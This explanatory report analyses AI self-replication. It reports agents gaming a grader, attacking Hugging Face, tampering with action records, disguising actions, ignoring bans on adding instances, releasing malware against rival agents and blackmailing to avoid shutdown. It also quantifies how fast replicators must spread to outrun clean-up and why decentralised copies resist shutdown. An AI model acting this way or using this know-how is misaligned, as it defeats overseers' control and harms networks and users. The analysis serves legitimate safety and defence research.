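In all the main replication experiments, researchers told the agents to copy themselves or set them up to do so. Outside a laboratory, a criminal or a hobbyist might give the same order. An agent might also copy itself without an order, because copies would help with some other task. Even if no person or agent intends the system to spread, the variants that multiply fastest will become the most common. The evidence is much stronger for human orders than for the other two causes.

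### People who want software to spread

People have released self-spreading software since the early internet. The graduate student who wrote the Morris worm in 1988 apparently didn't intend to do damage, but the worm copied itself far more often than he planned and slowed thousands of machines. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the WannaCry worm and the Russian military for NotPetya. Criminals build botnets to use themselves or rent out.

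Hackers already give orders to AI agents. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an espionage campaign in which a hacking group split its work among Claude sub-agents to get around the model's safeguards. This shows that such groups can get a closed model to do harmful work, but not that they want one that copies itself. A gang that rents out a botnet needs to control it, and an agent that makes its own decisions on thousands of machines is harder to control than a fixed program. Someone who only wants to cause damage, or to see what happens, has less reason to avoid using a self-copying agent.

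#### Spore.fun

Some developers have built agents to earn money and reproduce. The best-documented case is Spore.fun, launched in December 2024 by Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, a platform for renting computing power with cryptocurrency. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) follows the project for four months, drawing on 17,214 posts by the original agent and two interviews with the developers.

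Each agent was a language model in a harness, with its own cryptocurrency wallet and an account on the social network X. It launched a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that people buy mostly as a joke or a gamble, and promoted it online. The proceeds paid for its computing. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the software created a child with its own wallet, its own coin and a copy of the parent's settings. The design called for small random changes to these settings, such as how often the agent posted. An agent whose coin missed the target by a deadline, such as 14 days, was supposed to delete itself.

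The original agent produced two child agents, called Adam and Eve, and the next three generations contained six, four and one. By May 2025, only the original was still running out of all 14 agents, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

Automated traders caused much of the damage by buying up the first supply of a new coin the moment a child launched, which left ordinary buyers with little reason to join in. The developers rewrote the launch procedure twice to protect new agents, and they kept a switch that could shut any agent down. X could also have stopped the agents from posting, since it limits automated posting and requires some of these accounts to have a verified phone number. The agents depended on people for customers, repairs and permission to post, even though the project's motto was that only AI should create AI.

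This was self-propagation, because the agents' posts helped raise the money for more agents. But the developers' rule determined when an agent reproduced, and ordinary code did the copying, so the language model didn't need a goal of reproducing or any knowledge of how to do it.

#### Earning enough to copy

Copying doesn't require a language model. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes EternalSeedBox, which pays Bitcoin for commercial servers and starts new instances of itself on them. Its developers call it the first self-replicating economic agent to acquire infrastructure through a commercial market. Spore.fun's agents had already rented computing power, though on a specialised cryptocurrency network.

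Earning money is harder for an agent than spending it. Qu and colleagues argue that the necessary parts already exist, including wallets, cloud servers and paid online work. But to reproduce, an agent must earn more than it spends, so that it can save for the next copy. Suppose a copy earns 12 dollars a day, spends 10 and needs 100 dollars to start another. It saves 2 dollars a day, so it can reproduce at most once every 50 days, and the population grows only if copies last more than 50 days on average.

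*OpenLife* (2026) suggests that even covering costs is difficult. Its agents had to support themselves on the open internet, but their mass posting drew little response and ways of earning money were closed to them. They adapted by writing more distinctive material and building closer relationships, and when one agent exposed a fraudulent job marketplace, the others got a warning. These skills are useful to a system that has to survive online, but they don't cover the cost of a server.

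### The argument from goals

An agent might also copy itself as a means to some other end. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom made the general form of this argument long before today's agents existed. Very different goals, they pointed out, can require the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. Applied to copying, the argument has four premises:

1. An agent has a goal.
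2. More copies of the agent would help to achieve it.
3. The agent recognises this.
4. Nothing else it values, and no rule it follows, stops it.

If all four premises are true and the agent can copy itself, it will do so unless something outside the agent prevents it. A goal as ordinary as keeping a website online could be enough, so the agent doesn't need to want to survive or enjoy multiplying. However, any of the premises could be false.

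A language model gets its task from the harness, and most tasks end. An agent asked to fix a bug, for example, has nothing left to do once the tests pass. This supports the objection that language models don't have lasting goals, but the objection is getting weaker because people increasingly give agents jobs with no natural end, such as maintaining a service.

Whether more copies help depends on the work. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 cooperating agents found 266 security flaws in 15 software projects, while agents working separately found 21. The cooperating group used about four times as much text and searched more of the code. In the code that both searched, each flaw took roughly the same effort to find, so the gain came from more agents doing more work. But when groups of agents built a computer game, the share of their proposed changes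 that reached the shared program fell as the group grew from 10 agents to 80, steeply for the two oldest models.

A copy may also stop cooperating. Adam and Eve started with identical settings, but after about two weeks of different conversations, Adam was posting that its children should have no "human-interaction features", while Eve welcomed the public's suggestions for its own. An agent pursuing a goal would have a reason to hesitate before making a copy that might pursue a different one.

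An agent has to understand its own situation to see that copying would help. In one failed trial by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B was supposed to add instances of its own service but instead added instances of the first service in alphabetical order, which was someone else's program. This is weak evidence that stronger models would fail the same way, since several have already found and copied their own weights when told to.

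The last premise is the hardest to judge by argument alone. Developers train models to respect limits, but a model may not treat copying as off limits, or may give its task more weight than the limit. Useful evidence comes from observing what agents do when copying would help with their task and nobody has mentioned copying.

### Agents in charge of their own servers

*Dive into the Agent Matrix*, by Zhang and colleagues, tested this. In its load-balancing test, each agent had instructions to restore its service on a server cluster to a healthy state if requests piled up. The instructions didn't mention copying, but adding instances is the normal way to handle an overload. Three instances were enough, so an agent that added two was doing what the task required.

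The finding that over half of 21 models tended toward uncontrolled replication sounds stronger than the data behind it. Three models were counted twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without, so there were 18 distinct models. Of the 21 entries, 14 exceeded three instances at least once in ten load-balancing trials, but only seven did so in at least half the trials.

Much of the excess seems to come from adding more instances before checking whether the last one had taken effect. In one trial with reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B added an instance and the service was still overloaded. Its written reasoning raised the possibility that the new instance was still starting or that the figures were out of date, and it decided to check. Without reasoning, the model tended to jump straight to a larger number, such as five. Its rate of overuse fell from 70 percent without reasoning to 50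 percent with it, and that of the larger Qwen3-32B fell from 100 to 80 percent. With ten trials each, those differences could be chance, but the written reasoning makes it plausible that failing to check led to the overuse.

Zhang and colleagues then forbade some agents to consume or interfere with the cluster's resources, which ruled out adding instances. In another version, they kept the ban and warned agents that they would be shut down and replaced if they failed. The table shows how often each model added at least one instance.

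| Model | No ban | Ban | Ban and threat of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 90% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 100% | 90% | 90% |

o4-mini replicated in two of ten trials without the threat and three with it, and no other model replicated more under threat. This doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the threat made o4-mini more willing to replicate. Claude Sonnet 4 added instances in every trial despite the ban, although it never went above three, so the table doesn't support their conclusion that the Claude models obeyed the ban perfectly either. The results provide little evidence about self-preservation, but they show that a plain prohibition stopped one model completely and barely affected two others, which is a serious weakness if prohibitions are supposed to prevent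 copying.

In the second test, the agents had to keep their service available while an automatic process removed instances of it to free up resources. Zhang and colleagues call moving to a new deployment an escape, but they also count it as completing the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved most often, in seven trials out of ten. Claude Sonnet 4 had never created too many instances in the first test but did so in 90 percent of trials in this one, so restraint under one set of instructions was a poor guide to behaviour under another.

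The second test fits the argument from goals fairly well. The agents had a lasting goal, copies helped them pursue it, and many agents put it ahead of the cluster's need to reclaim resources. But people had assigned that goal, and the instructions told the agents to take "appropriate measures" against the reductions, so an agent could have behaved this way without caring whether it survived.

An earlier assessment from the same laboratory was less alarming. In July 2025, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* placed most models in its green zone for self-replication, which means they are suitable for routine use with monitoring. It put some reasoning models in the yellow zone, which calls for tighter controls, and none in the red zone, which calls for suspending development or deployment. All four people who wrote *Dive into the Agent Matrix* also worked on this assessment, so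 the two don't count as independent evidence. Their findings on reasoning also seem to conflict, since reasoning goes with higher risk in the July assessment and with less overuse in the later study.

Too many copies can be a nuisance even if no agent is trying to escape. Zhang and colleagues mention a misconfigured agent that added instances on a user's cluster indefinitely. Controlling this kind of error depends more on setting a spending limit than on understanding the agent's motives.

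### Claude agents with conflicting orders

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test in which agents, without being told to, released something that spreads. Three agents running the same Claude model worked on one program. Each was told to rewrite the program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at the start. Anthropic did 120 runs per model, each lasting four hours. The test was artificial but inspired by behaviour Anthropic had seen in ordinary use.

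The agents soon noticed that something was undoing their work and assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another, locked rivals out and released increasingly aggressive self-replicating malware. Anthropic doesn't report that any agent copied itself, so this wasn't a case of an AI system replicating itself.

It is still some of the best evidence for the middle of the argument from goals. The agents had an ordinary programming task, and nobody mentioned self-replicating code to them. They worked out for themselves that code that copied itself would help them win. An agent that can recognize the advantage of copying a small program may also be able to recognize the advantage of copying its own files.

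The models differed greatly in how much restraint they showed. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, while 98 percent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent admitted that it had "behaved badly".

However, more capable models weren't simply more peaceful, since the Mythos models often locked their rivals out before making peace. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. Giving up the task was mildly disobedient, but it also suggests that these agents hold their goals less rigidly than the argument assumes.

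### The Hugging Face break-in

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a much larger case of agents doing something nobody had asked them to do. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for a total of six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. While looking for ways to cheat, these agents discovered they could leave messages for one another.

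About 1,200 agents joined the resulting message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answer that was supposed to prove success. But they had read the paper that describes the test and concluded that the scoring system would check how they had obtained the answer. So they set out to deceive the scorer, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI hadn't switched on the check they expected, so as far as METR could tell, their first cheat would have worked.

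The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because it seemed useful to the group and they were inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part. Most of these agents crossed a limit they could identify, which weakens any argument that relies on the fourth premise being false.

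The incident supports the idea that an ordinary goal can lead to drastic steps, but it is much weaker evidence that agents seek to multiply. OpenAI started the agents, and their main joint projects were to replace the programs they had to attack, alter the records of their actions and tamper with the grading. With so many agents already running, more copies may have been of little use.

The agents also didn't protect themselves. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, and some crashed or ended their own runs while sending useful information to the rest. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. This self-sacrifice doesn't fit a drive for individual survival, although an agent that works for a group might still see a reason to enlarge the group.

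The project did spread. Newly started agents found the board, read about the plans and joined in, and a later agent took over as organiser from the one that had set up the board. The project could therefore outlast the agents that started it. It spread through text, much like a self-propagating prompt, and OpenAI supplied the agents that read that text.

METR's account of the motive has limits. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Around 7 percent of the transcripts contained actions an agent had disguised, though all the examples the investigators found were small. The investigation also stopped at 13 July, before the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's systems.

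There is separate evidence that models sometimes try to stay in operation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier staged tests in which models from across the industry blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown. A model could also try to avoid a shutdown by copying itself elsewhere. The closest example in the evidence here is the agents on the server cluster, but they had orders to keep their service running.

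### Selection without a goal

Selection can make a population better at spreading even if none of its members has a goal. It requires three conditions:

- Variation: the copies differ from one another.
- Inheritance: new copies resemble the ones they came from.
- Unequal success: the inherited differences affect how many lasting copies each one produces.

The growth equation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose two types of agent produce new copies at the same rate, but defenders remove 10 percent of one type per day and 5 percent of the other. The ratio of the harder-to-remove type to the other then grows by a factor of e^(0.05t) over t days. If the harder-to-remove type starts as 1 percent of the population, it makes up half after about 92 days. The result is the same when free machines run short, as long as the shortage slows both types equally.

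Dan Hendrycks applied this reasoning to the whole AI industry in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that companies and armed forces under competitive pressure will adopt whichever systems give them an advantage and let those systems make more and more of their decisions. Systems that deceive people, gain power and look after their own interests would tend to outlast more considerate ones. No developer has to intend this outcome, because any who refuse to take part lose ground to competitors.

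At present, though, people do most of the selecting. They decide which models to train, buy and withdraw, which is more like breeding dogs than like evolution in the wild, and they can favour obedience as breeders do. But they can select only for traits they can see. Users kept GPT-4o in service for longer than OpenAI had planned because they were attached to it, and people can become attached to a model that isn't safe. People also don't control selection among copies that run without an owner.

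#### Can language models evolve?

Copying a weights file meets the condition of inheritance because each copy is exact. However, as Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, exact copies have no differences for selection to act on. A model that spreads by copying its file can therefore multiply without evolving.

Hintze therefore built language models that reproduce less exactly. Each has at most about 1.2 million parameters and has learned to write out a short program that serves as its genome, like the description in von Neumann's machine. Running this program trains a new model to write out the same program. Because the model picks each character with some randomness, it occasionally makes mistakes, which act as mutations.

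The simplest of these genomes was 1,791 characters long. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies, and every mutation in the other 17 was fatal, because almost any change to a short program breaks it. Hintze then added comments, text that the model copies but the computer ignores. One model acquired a harmless change in a comment, and all 20 of its offspring inherited it. Further experiments showed that selection could improve such models and adapt them to narrow conditions.

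Selection also favoured more accurate copying. Most mutations do harm, so a lineage with fewer of them leaves more working offspring. Living things can't copy perfectly, partly because accurate copying uses resources. A small language model can memorise its genome so well that its mutation rate falls to zero. Its evolution then stops, so it can't adapt to a new defence, though it can keep multiplying.

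This route isn't practical for large models because a parent would have to train each child from scratch. Even Qwen3-0.6B, a very small commercial model, needed billions of tokens and days of GPU time to train one child. The child received the genome almost intact but only part of its parent's knowledge. When Hintze treated the weights as the genome and let them mutate, the lineages broke down, stopped changing, or adapted a little and then stalled.

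#### Evolution in the text files

An agent's notes, prompt and harness can change while its weights stay the same. Selection could then act on those files, and Hintze's point about exact copies would not apply to them. The small model that installed software more reliably after reading its predecessors' notes had already inherited useful information from them.

*What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* describes how selection might work in a market. One agent tries lower prices, wins more jobs and passes the strategy on to its descendants. Another takes on jobs that are too hard, runs out of money and disappears. Because agents change by reflecting on their experience, they could improve much faster than through random mutation. This is a thought experiment, but agents could supply both the variation and the inheritance that selection needs by writing notes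 for their successors.

Real agents may vary less than the story suggests. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time with the same model, 18 of them chose the same name for their working version of a program. Agents with different histories should differ more, as Adam and Eve did. But a population built on one model might still make the same mistake everywhere at once, which would help defenders.

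Spore.fun came closest to testing selection outside a laboratory, and it shows why unequal success isn't enough for selection to improve agents. Some agents did far better than others, but Hu and Rong found that public excitement could affect an agent's success more than anything in its settings. Selection can't improve a trait that has little effect on which agents reproduce. The developers also kept changing the rules to save new agents, and 13 descendants are too few to distinguish skill from luck.

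All three conditions would be easier to meet in a large population that ran for months without an owner, and it wouldn't matter much whether a criminal, a careless user or an agent had started it. Suppose someone releases agents that all stop on command, but a few lose that instruction while rewriting their own files. When the owner sends the command, only those few keep running. At the rates in the earlier example, even one survivor would have about a 70 percent chance of founding a new population in which no agent would stop on command.

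## Whether a spreading population could be stopped

A single copy is about as easy to delete as any other program. A population is harder to get rid of because the copies that defenders miss keep multiplying. If copies double every three days and defenders delete 99.9 percent of 100,000 copies and then stop, the remaining 100 will grow back to 100,000 in about a month. If defenders instead keep deleting copies, but only slightly faster than new ones start, so that the population of 100,000 shrinks by about 5 percent a day, the last copy disappears after about 230 days.

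The pessimistic argument is that defenders would lose because the copies could buy or steal computing power, would multiply faster than anyone removed them, and could not all be shut off from one place. Each of these claims is partly true, and how far it holds depends on the kind of hardware the copies use.

### Renting chips and stealing them

Renting GPUs for a large population is expensive. If a GPU costs 1.50 dollars an hour, 100,000 copies with one GPU each would need about 1.3 billion dollars a year. Several copies can share a GPU, which lowers the bill, but the agents in Spore.fun and OpenLife struggled to earn even modest sums.

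Fraud might pay better than honest work, and police have never managed to stop people from committing it online. It is probably easier to stop an AI from spending the money on chips, because far fewer companies rent out GPUs than handle payments. Even so, one server with eight 80 GB GPUs could hold a trillion-parameter model at four bits per parameter, and a customer who wants one looks like any small company or university laboratory.

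The hosting company may also prefer not to ask whether a customer is an AI. Ånestrand (2025), in *AI 2027*, describes a fictional scenario called the Rogue Replication Timeline, which branches off from an earlier one also named AI 2027. In it, a cloud provider notices several accounts paying for large amounts of computing in cryptocurrency, and realises that the customer may be an AI. Reporting it would probably mean confiscation without compensation, so the provider, or a dishonest employee, copies the model's weights and sells access to them. Real hosting companies would also lose revenue by turning such customers away.

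Copies that steal their computing power don't have to earn anything, but they need machines that can run a model. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reports that Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, sees this as a weakness that older botnets lacked and calls it "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". Lee argues that a conventional botnet costs its operator very little to run, while a swarm of AI agents needs either a commercial model, whose owner can cut off access, or an open one running on computing that the attackers have to pay for.

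This constraint is real, but it can be evaded. Anthropic has seen malicious users switch to open models after running into Claude's safeguards, so cutting off an account may only push the user to another model. The Toronto worm ran an open model on its victims' GPUs, so it had nothing to pay for. How much Lee's point matters therefore depends on how many GPU servers are badly protected.

Anthropic extrapolates that two million cheap household devices would provide only as much computing power as a few dozen data-centre chips. In *Could AI really take over the internet?*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told CBS News that agents would need human help to get much more computing power than that, since advanced chips are scarce and governments restrict their export.

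But a botnet can do damage with hardly any computing power. Engadget reports that in 2016 the operators of the Mirai botnet aimed it at Sony's PlayStation Network and also hit Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites. Amazon, PayPal, Twitter and other sites went offline for many users in the United States and Europe. Sony estimated that it lost $2.7 million in revenue. A shortage of chips would limit how much skilled work the copies of an AI could do, but they could still send just as much traffic.

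### What the clean-up of Mirai implies

Mirai infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day, according to 凤凰网's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese news article. If it started from one device, it doubled 16 times that day, or about every 90 minutes. It peaked that November at just over 600,000 devices, only 3.2 doublings later. Growth must have slowed sharply after the first day, as one would expect once a worm has infected the easiest hosts.

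An AI replicator on cheap devices would spread much more slowly at first. Zhou and Freeman expect its population to double over days, which gives clean-up a better chance of working.

*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence on how fast clean-up can work. Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly divided Mirai-infected customers of a European internet provider, which had several million customers in total, into three groups. The provider quarantined the first group, limiting their connections to 41 approved sites, and showed them instructions for cleaning their devices. It emailed the second group and told the third nothing for 14 days. A customer counted as clean only if no sign of infection appeared in the three weeks after that.

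The table adds three groups that Çetin and colleagues only observed. Its last two columns convert their results into the terms of the growth equation.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time | Removal rate d, per day | Break-even doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, improved instructions | 40 | 92% | 26 hours | 0.180 | 3.8 days |
| Quarantine, older instructions (observed) | 97 | 88% | 27 hours | 0.151 | 4.6 days |
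| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours | 0.105 | 6.6 days |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours | 0.096 | 7.2 days |
| Cheaper consumer brand, no notice (observed) | 61 | 74% | 51 hours | 0.096 | 7.2 days |
| Business customers, no notice (observed) | 62 | 58% | 198 hours | 0.062 | 11.2 days |

In the first row, 8 percent of infections remain after 14 days. If the removal rate d is constant, e^(−14d) = 0.08, so d = −ln(0.08)/14, or about 0.18 a day. To survive quarantine at this rate, a replicator needs a copying rate b above 0.18 a day. With no removals, its population would then double in less than ln 2/0.18, or about 3.8 days.

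That threshold is a rough estimate. With only 40 customers, the true share of clean devices could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to 97 percent, which puts the break-even point anywhere from 6 days down to 2.8. The removal rate also wasn't constant, since 88 percent of the quarantined infections were gone within five days and the rest lingered. And the 14 days began only when the provider learned of an infection, so a copy could already have spread by then.

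Even so, the comparison with Anthropic's television boxes suggests that quarantining every infected customer would probably stop Gemma4-26B-A4B and might stop the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. If every installation succeeded, the population would double in the time one installation takes, which is 1.2 to 2.1 days for the smaller model and 3 to 6.3 days for the larger one. If only one attempt in three succeeded, as in Palisade's tests of Qwen3.6-27B, doubling would take 2.8 to 5.1 days for the smaller model and 7 to 15 days for the larger one.

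The same removal rate would have slowed the Toronto worm but not stopped it. The worm doubled about every 1.6 days on its test network, and with removals it would have doubled every 2.7 days. But the worm attacked company machines, where removal depends more on the company's security staff than on its internet provider.

A model split over many devices is especially vulnerable to clean-up because it stops working when it loses any one of them. If 15 boxes in different homes each had a removal rate of 0.18 a day, the group would lose its first box after about nine hours on average. Even at the rate for customers who got no notice, the group would last only about 17 hours. The larger model needs at least 71 hours to install anything. The replicator could store each part of the model on several boxes, but then the same number of boxes would hold fewer copies.

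#### Infections that the provider doesn't see

The 92 percent figure covers only customers the provider quarantined. It relied on a daily list of infected addresses from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation. On a typical day, the list included only about a tenth of the infected addresses the researchers detected. The researchers detected more because they monitored a large block of unused internet addresses, which Mirai kept trying to infect.

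If a tenth of infections disappear at the quarantine rate and the rest at the rate for customers who got no notice, the average rate is about 0.105 a day. A replicator could then keep growing with a doubling time of up to 6.6 days. Quarantining so few customers works about as well as emailing everyone, which had no measurable effect.

The removal rate without notice may also be too optimistic for an AI replicator. Mirai is stored only in a device's working memory, so anyone who unplugs an infected camera removes it. A program that restarts automatically would survive unplugging. If no infections disappeared on their own and the provider reached only a tenth of them, the removal rate would fall to 0.018 a day, and a replicator that doubled every five weeks could still spread. This is close to a worst case, since a daily list would catch different devices on different days.

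Cleaning infected devices did not eliminate the Mirai worm. Çetin and colleagues found that most infections in their study disappeared within two weeks, even without a notice, but the overall level of Mirai infection stayed roughly constant during the same period because new infections replaced the old ones. Mirai's source code was public, and new versions had begun to attack other kinds of connection.

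Individual customers were more successful. Only 5 of the 97 in the earlier quarantine group were reinfected in the next five months, although vulnerable devices in the researchers' laboratory caught Mirai again within minutes. Çetin and colleagues could not explain the difference. Many customers had mistakenly run antivirus software on a computer when a different device was infected.

Quarantine also works for other malware. Çetin, Altena and colleagues studied 1,208 quarantined customers in 2017. About two-thirds used an option to release themselves, and 71 percent of these had cleaned up their infection during their first quarantine.

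The main obstacle is that providers gain little from quarantining customers. The provider in the Mirai study never quarantined business customers or those of its cheaper brand, and it sometimes emailed customers instead because the quarantine system was full. Like the cloud company in Ånestrand's story, an internet provider is well placed to remove copies but has to pay for the work.

### What a central shutdown could reach

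Police usually attack a botnet by seizing the servers that send its commands. On 19 March 2026, the US Justice Department announced a joint operation with Germany and Canada against four botnets that had infected more than 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. The Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网) reports that the botnets' operators had rented out the devices and used them in hundreds of thousands of attacks.

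Seizing the servers stops the commands, but the devices stay vulnerable. Ten years after Mirai, Kimwolf still found more than two million to infect.

Zhou and Freeman warn that a replicator with its own weights would have no such central point. Each copy could choose its next target without instructions, so nobody could stop the population by seizing a server or arresting the person who released it. The internet's design would help the population survive. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told CBS News that the internet has "no central switch to flip" and that its builders meant it to survive the loss of any part. He was arguing that AI could not take over the internet, but the same design also means that defenders have no single place from which to remove the copies.

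Real systems may have more weak points than this ideal replicator. If copies download their weights from a public website, the site's owner can remove the file, though other sites may have it too. The Toronto worm depended on its GPU machines, and the agent in Anthropic's eight-node experiment depended on one server. Any agent that uses a closed model depends on the company that runs the model.

A rogue deployment inside an AI company is a different case because the company owns all the hardware. This is consistent with METR's judgement that agents there could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not sustain them against serious countermeasures.

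### Visible traffic, hardened devices and stronger models

Cybersecurity experts have also argued that AI models are too big to move around efficiently, as Global News reports in *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026). Moving them would also make the replicator easier to notice. This objection is strong for a trillion-parameter model but weaker for a small one. A 4 GB file is about as much data as two hours of high-definition video, so a television box that downloads one won't stand out by volume alone. Sending the same file to a stranger's device is more conspicuous, because televisions rarely upload much. But someone has to look for that pattern, and the Mirai study suggests that many providers don't look very hard.

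Better-protected devices would reduce both the number of possible hosts and the share of attempts that succeed, so b would fall and defenders wouldn't have to remove copies as fast. Michael Bailey, the Georgia Tech professor who studied Mirai, told Engadget that "even misbehaving agents are going to have a hard time" against hardened devices. That is probably true of any one device, but a replicator can move on to a weaker one. If a third of attempts succeed and owners secure half of the vulnerable devices, the success rate falls to about a sixth, as long as the replicator can't tell in advance which devices are secure. Copies would then spread about half as fast, which would be enough to stop a population that had been copying itself only slightly faster than defenders removed it.

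Defenders will usually have stronger models too. In Ånestrand's scenario, the leading AI companies help governments suppress rogue agents, which are much less capable than the companies' own systems. An internet provider could use such a system to identify customers with infected devices, which was the weakest step in the Mirai clean-up. A model can also find a security flaw and write a repair. But many cheap devices never receive updates, and a defender can't legally break into millions of home devices to install the repairs. A replicator can spread to those devices without permission, which partly makes up for its weaker model.

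Safety training is unlikely to stop an open-weight model that someone wants to release. Chris Canal's company, EquiStamp, tested ways of removing safeguards from models and found that "basically any strategy you Google" works.

### Dario Amodei's botnet warning

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and he argued for slowing the development of more capable models.

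The Hugging Face attack did little harm, but he argues that a more capable swarm that was equally misaligned could have been catastrophic. His warning is about what agents might be able to do if capabilities keep rising and their behaviour doesn't improve.

The Hugging Face incident shows that hundreds of agents can cooperate on an attack they recognise as wrong. It is weaker evidence that they could sustain a persistent botnet, which has to keep running after its owners try to shut it down. The agents never had to do that, because OpenAI was supplying their computing power.

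Sabin adds that OpenAI had switched off the agents' safety classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous activity, because it was testing the agents' hacking skills. This is a good reason to expect less trouble from the same models in ordinary use. It doesn't apply to an open-weight model on someone else's computer, because nobody there has to run a classifier.

Security professionals disagreed about the warning, partly because they were judging different claims. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said taking over the entire internet would be expensive and nearly impossible because it contains so many different networks and technologies. She thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, found the idea of a malicious swarm far-fetched and complained that such predictions leave out the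 steps between the concept and reality.

Others thought agents could do great damage without controlling everything. Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security company Doppel, said persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that an attack "doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that agents could paralyse the internet, accepted that they might cut off a region by hacking a power station.

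AI can also help people build a worm that contains no AI. Sabin describes how researchers at Calif used AI models to help create a worm that could take over WeChat accounts and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking anything. Such a worm doesn't need a GPU on the machines it infects, so the limit Lee describes doesn't apply to it. But it also can't work out new attacks as it spreads, which makes it easier to stop with a single fix.

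Anthropic's experiments with cheap devices, published a month after the essay, filled in some of the missing steps but didn't settle the argument. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Global News that running a small model on cheap televisions was no security crisis, and saw some "vendor exaggeration" in the announcement. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was more worried, because there might be no single place to shut down a worm that could improvise its attacks. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought autonomous spread was worth considering but said its likelihood was unknown: "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed" (Geo News, *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*, 2026).

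Amodei's forecast of 6 to 12 months falls between March and September 2027, so it's too early to tell whether he is right. There is little evidence that AI could take over the whole internet. A botnet of several million devices that uses AI to find new hosts is much more plausible, since criminals have already built networks of that size without AI.

### The Rogue Replication Timeline and what happened

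Ånestrand's Rogue Replication Timeline made a more specific forecast in May 2025, and the forecast date has now passed. In the scenario, a developer releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model in mid-2026. Some people run it carelessly, while others deliberately send out copies with money and instructions to copy themselves. By November 2026, about 100,000 copies are running without human control.

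In the scenario, about 70 percent of the AI copies earn money, 20 percent carry out cyberwarfare for governments, 7 percent pursue miscellaneous goals and 3 percent try to cause destruction. Governments can't remove them all without closing most data centres, which would cost too much, so they build systems to monitor computing power and go after the most harmful copies first.

The scenario was roughly right about what models would be able to do. By May and June 2026, open-weight models were copying themselves onto deliberately vulnerable machines. But there is no public sign of the spreading population, and at the end of October Bailey told Engadget that self-replicating models were still "in the future".

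A small group of copies could exist without anyone knowing. In September 2026, investigators attributed a May attack on RubyGems, a library of shared software, to OpenAI agents, though RubyGems had not confirmed this when 凤凰网 reported it. But 100,000 copies would be much harder to miss. In the scenario, 20,000 of them would be fighting a cyberwar and 3,000 would be trying to do things like disable power grids and ports. The forecast of 100,000 was almost certainly wrong.

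The copying speed the scenario assumed was possible. Growing from one copy to 100,000 between the start of July and the middle of November takes 16.6 doublings, or one about every eight days, and the Toronto worm doubled five times as fast on its test network. If people had released many copies at the start, even slower growth would have been enough. The scenario probably failed because it overestimated how many people would release such agents, how well the agents could pay for themselves or how easily they would find usable machines.

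One missed date is weak evidence about later years, especially because open-weight models keep improving. The scenario's next figure is about one million copies in early 2027.

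## What copyable workers would do to growth, wages and prices

A company that owns its AI copies can buy more chips openly, while a rogue population has to steal computing power or pay for it without attracting attention. If each copy does work that earns more than the copy costs, the company can reinvest the profit in more copies. The number of copies can therefore grow without any AI system escaping or even copying itself.

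### When output can buy labour

A production function describes how much an economy can make from its inputs. The two standard inputs are labour and capital, which includes machines, buildings and other things people have made. An economy can turn some of its output into more capital but not into more people, so each extra unit of capital eventually adds less output. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) gives the example of handing out more and more laptops. They make people more productive at first, but eventually nobody is left to use the extra ones.

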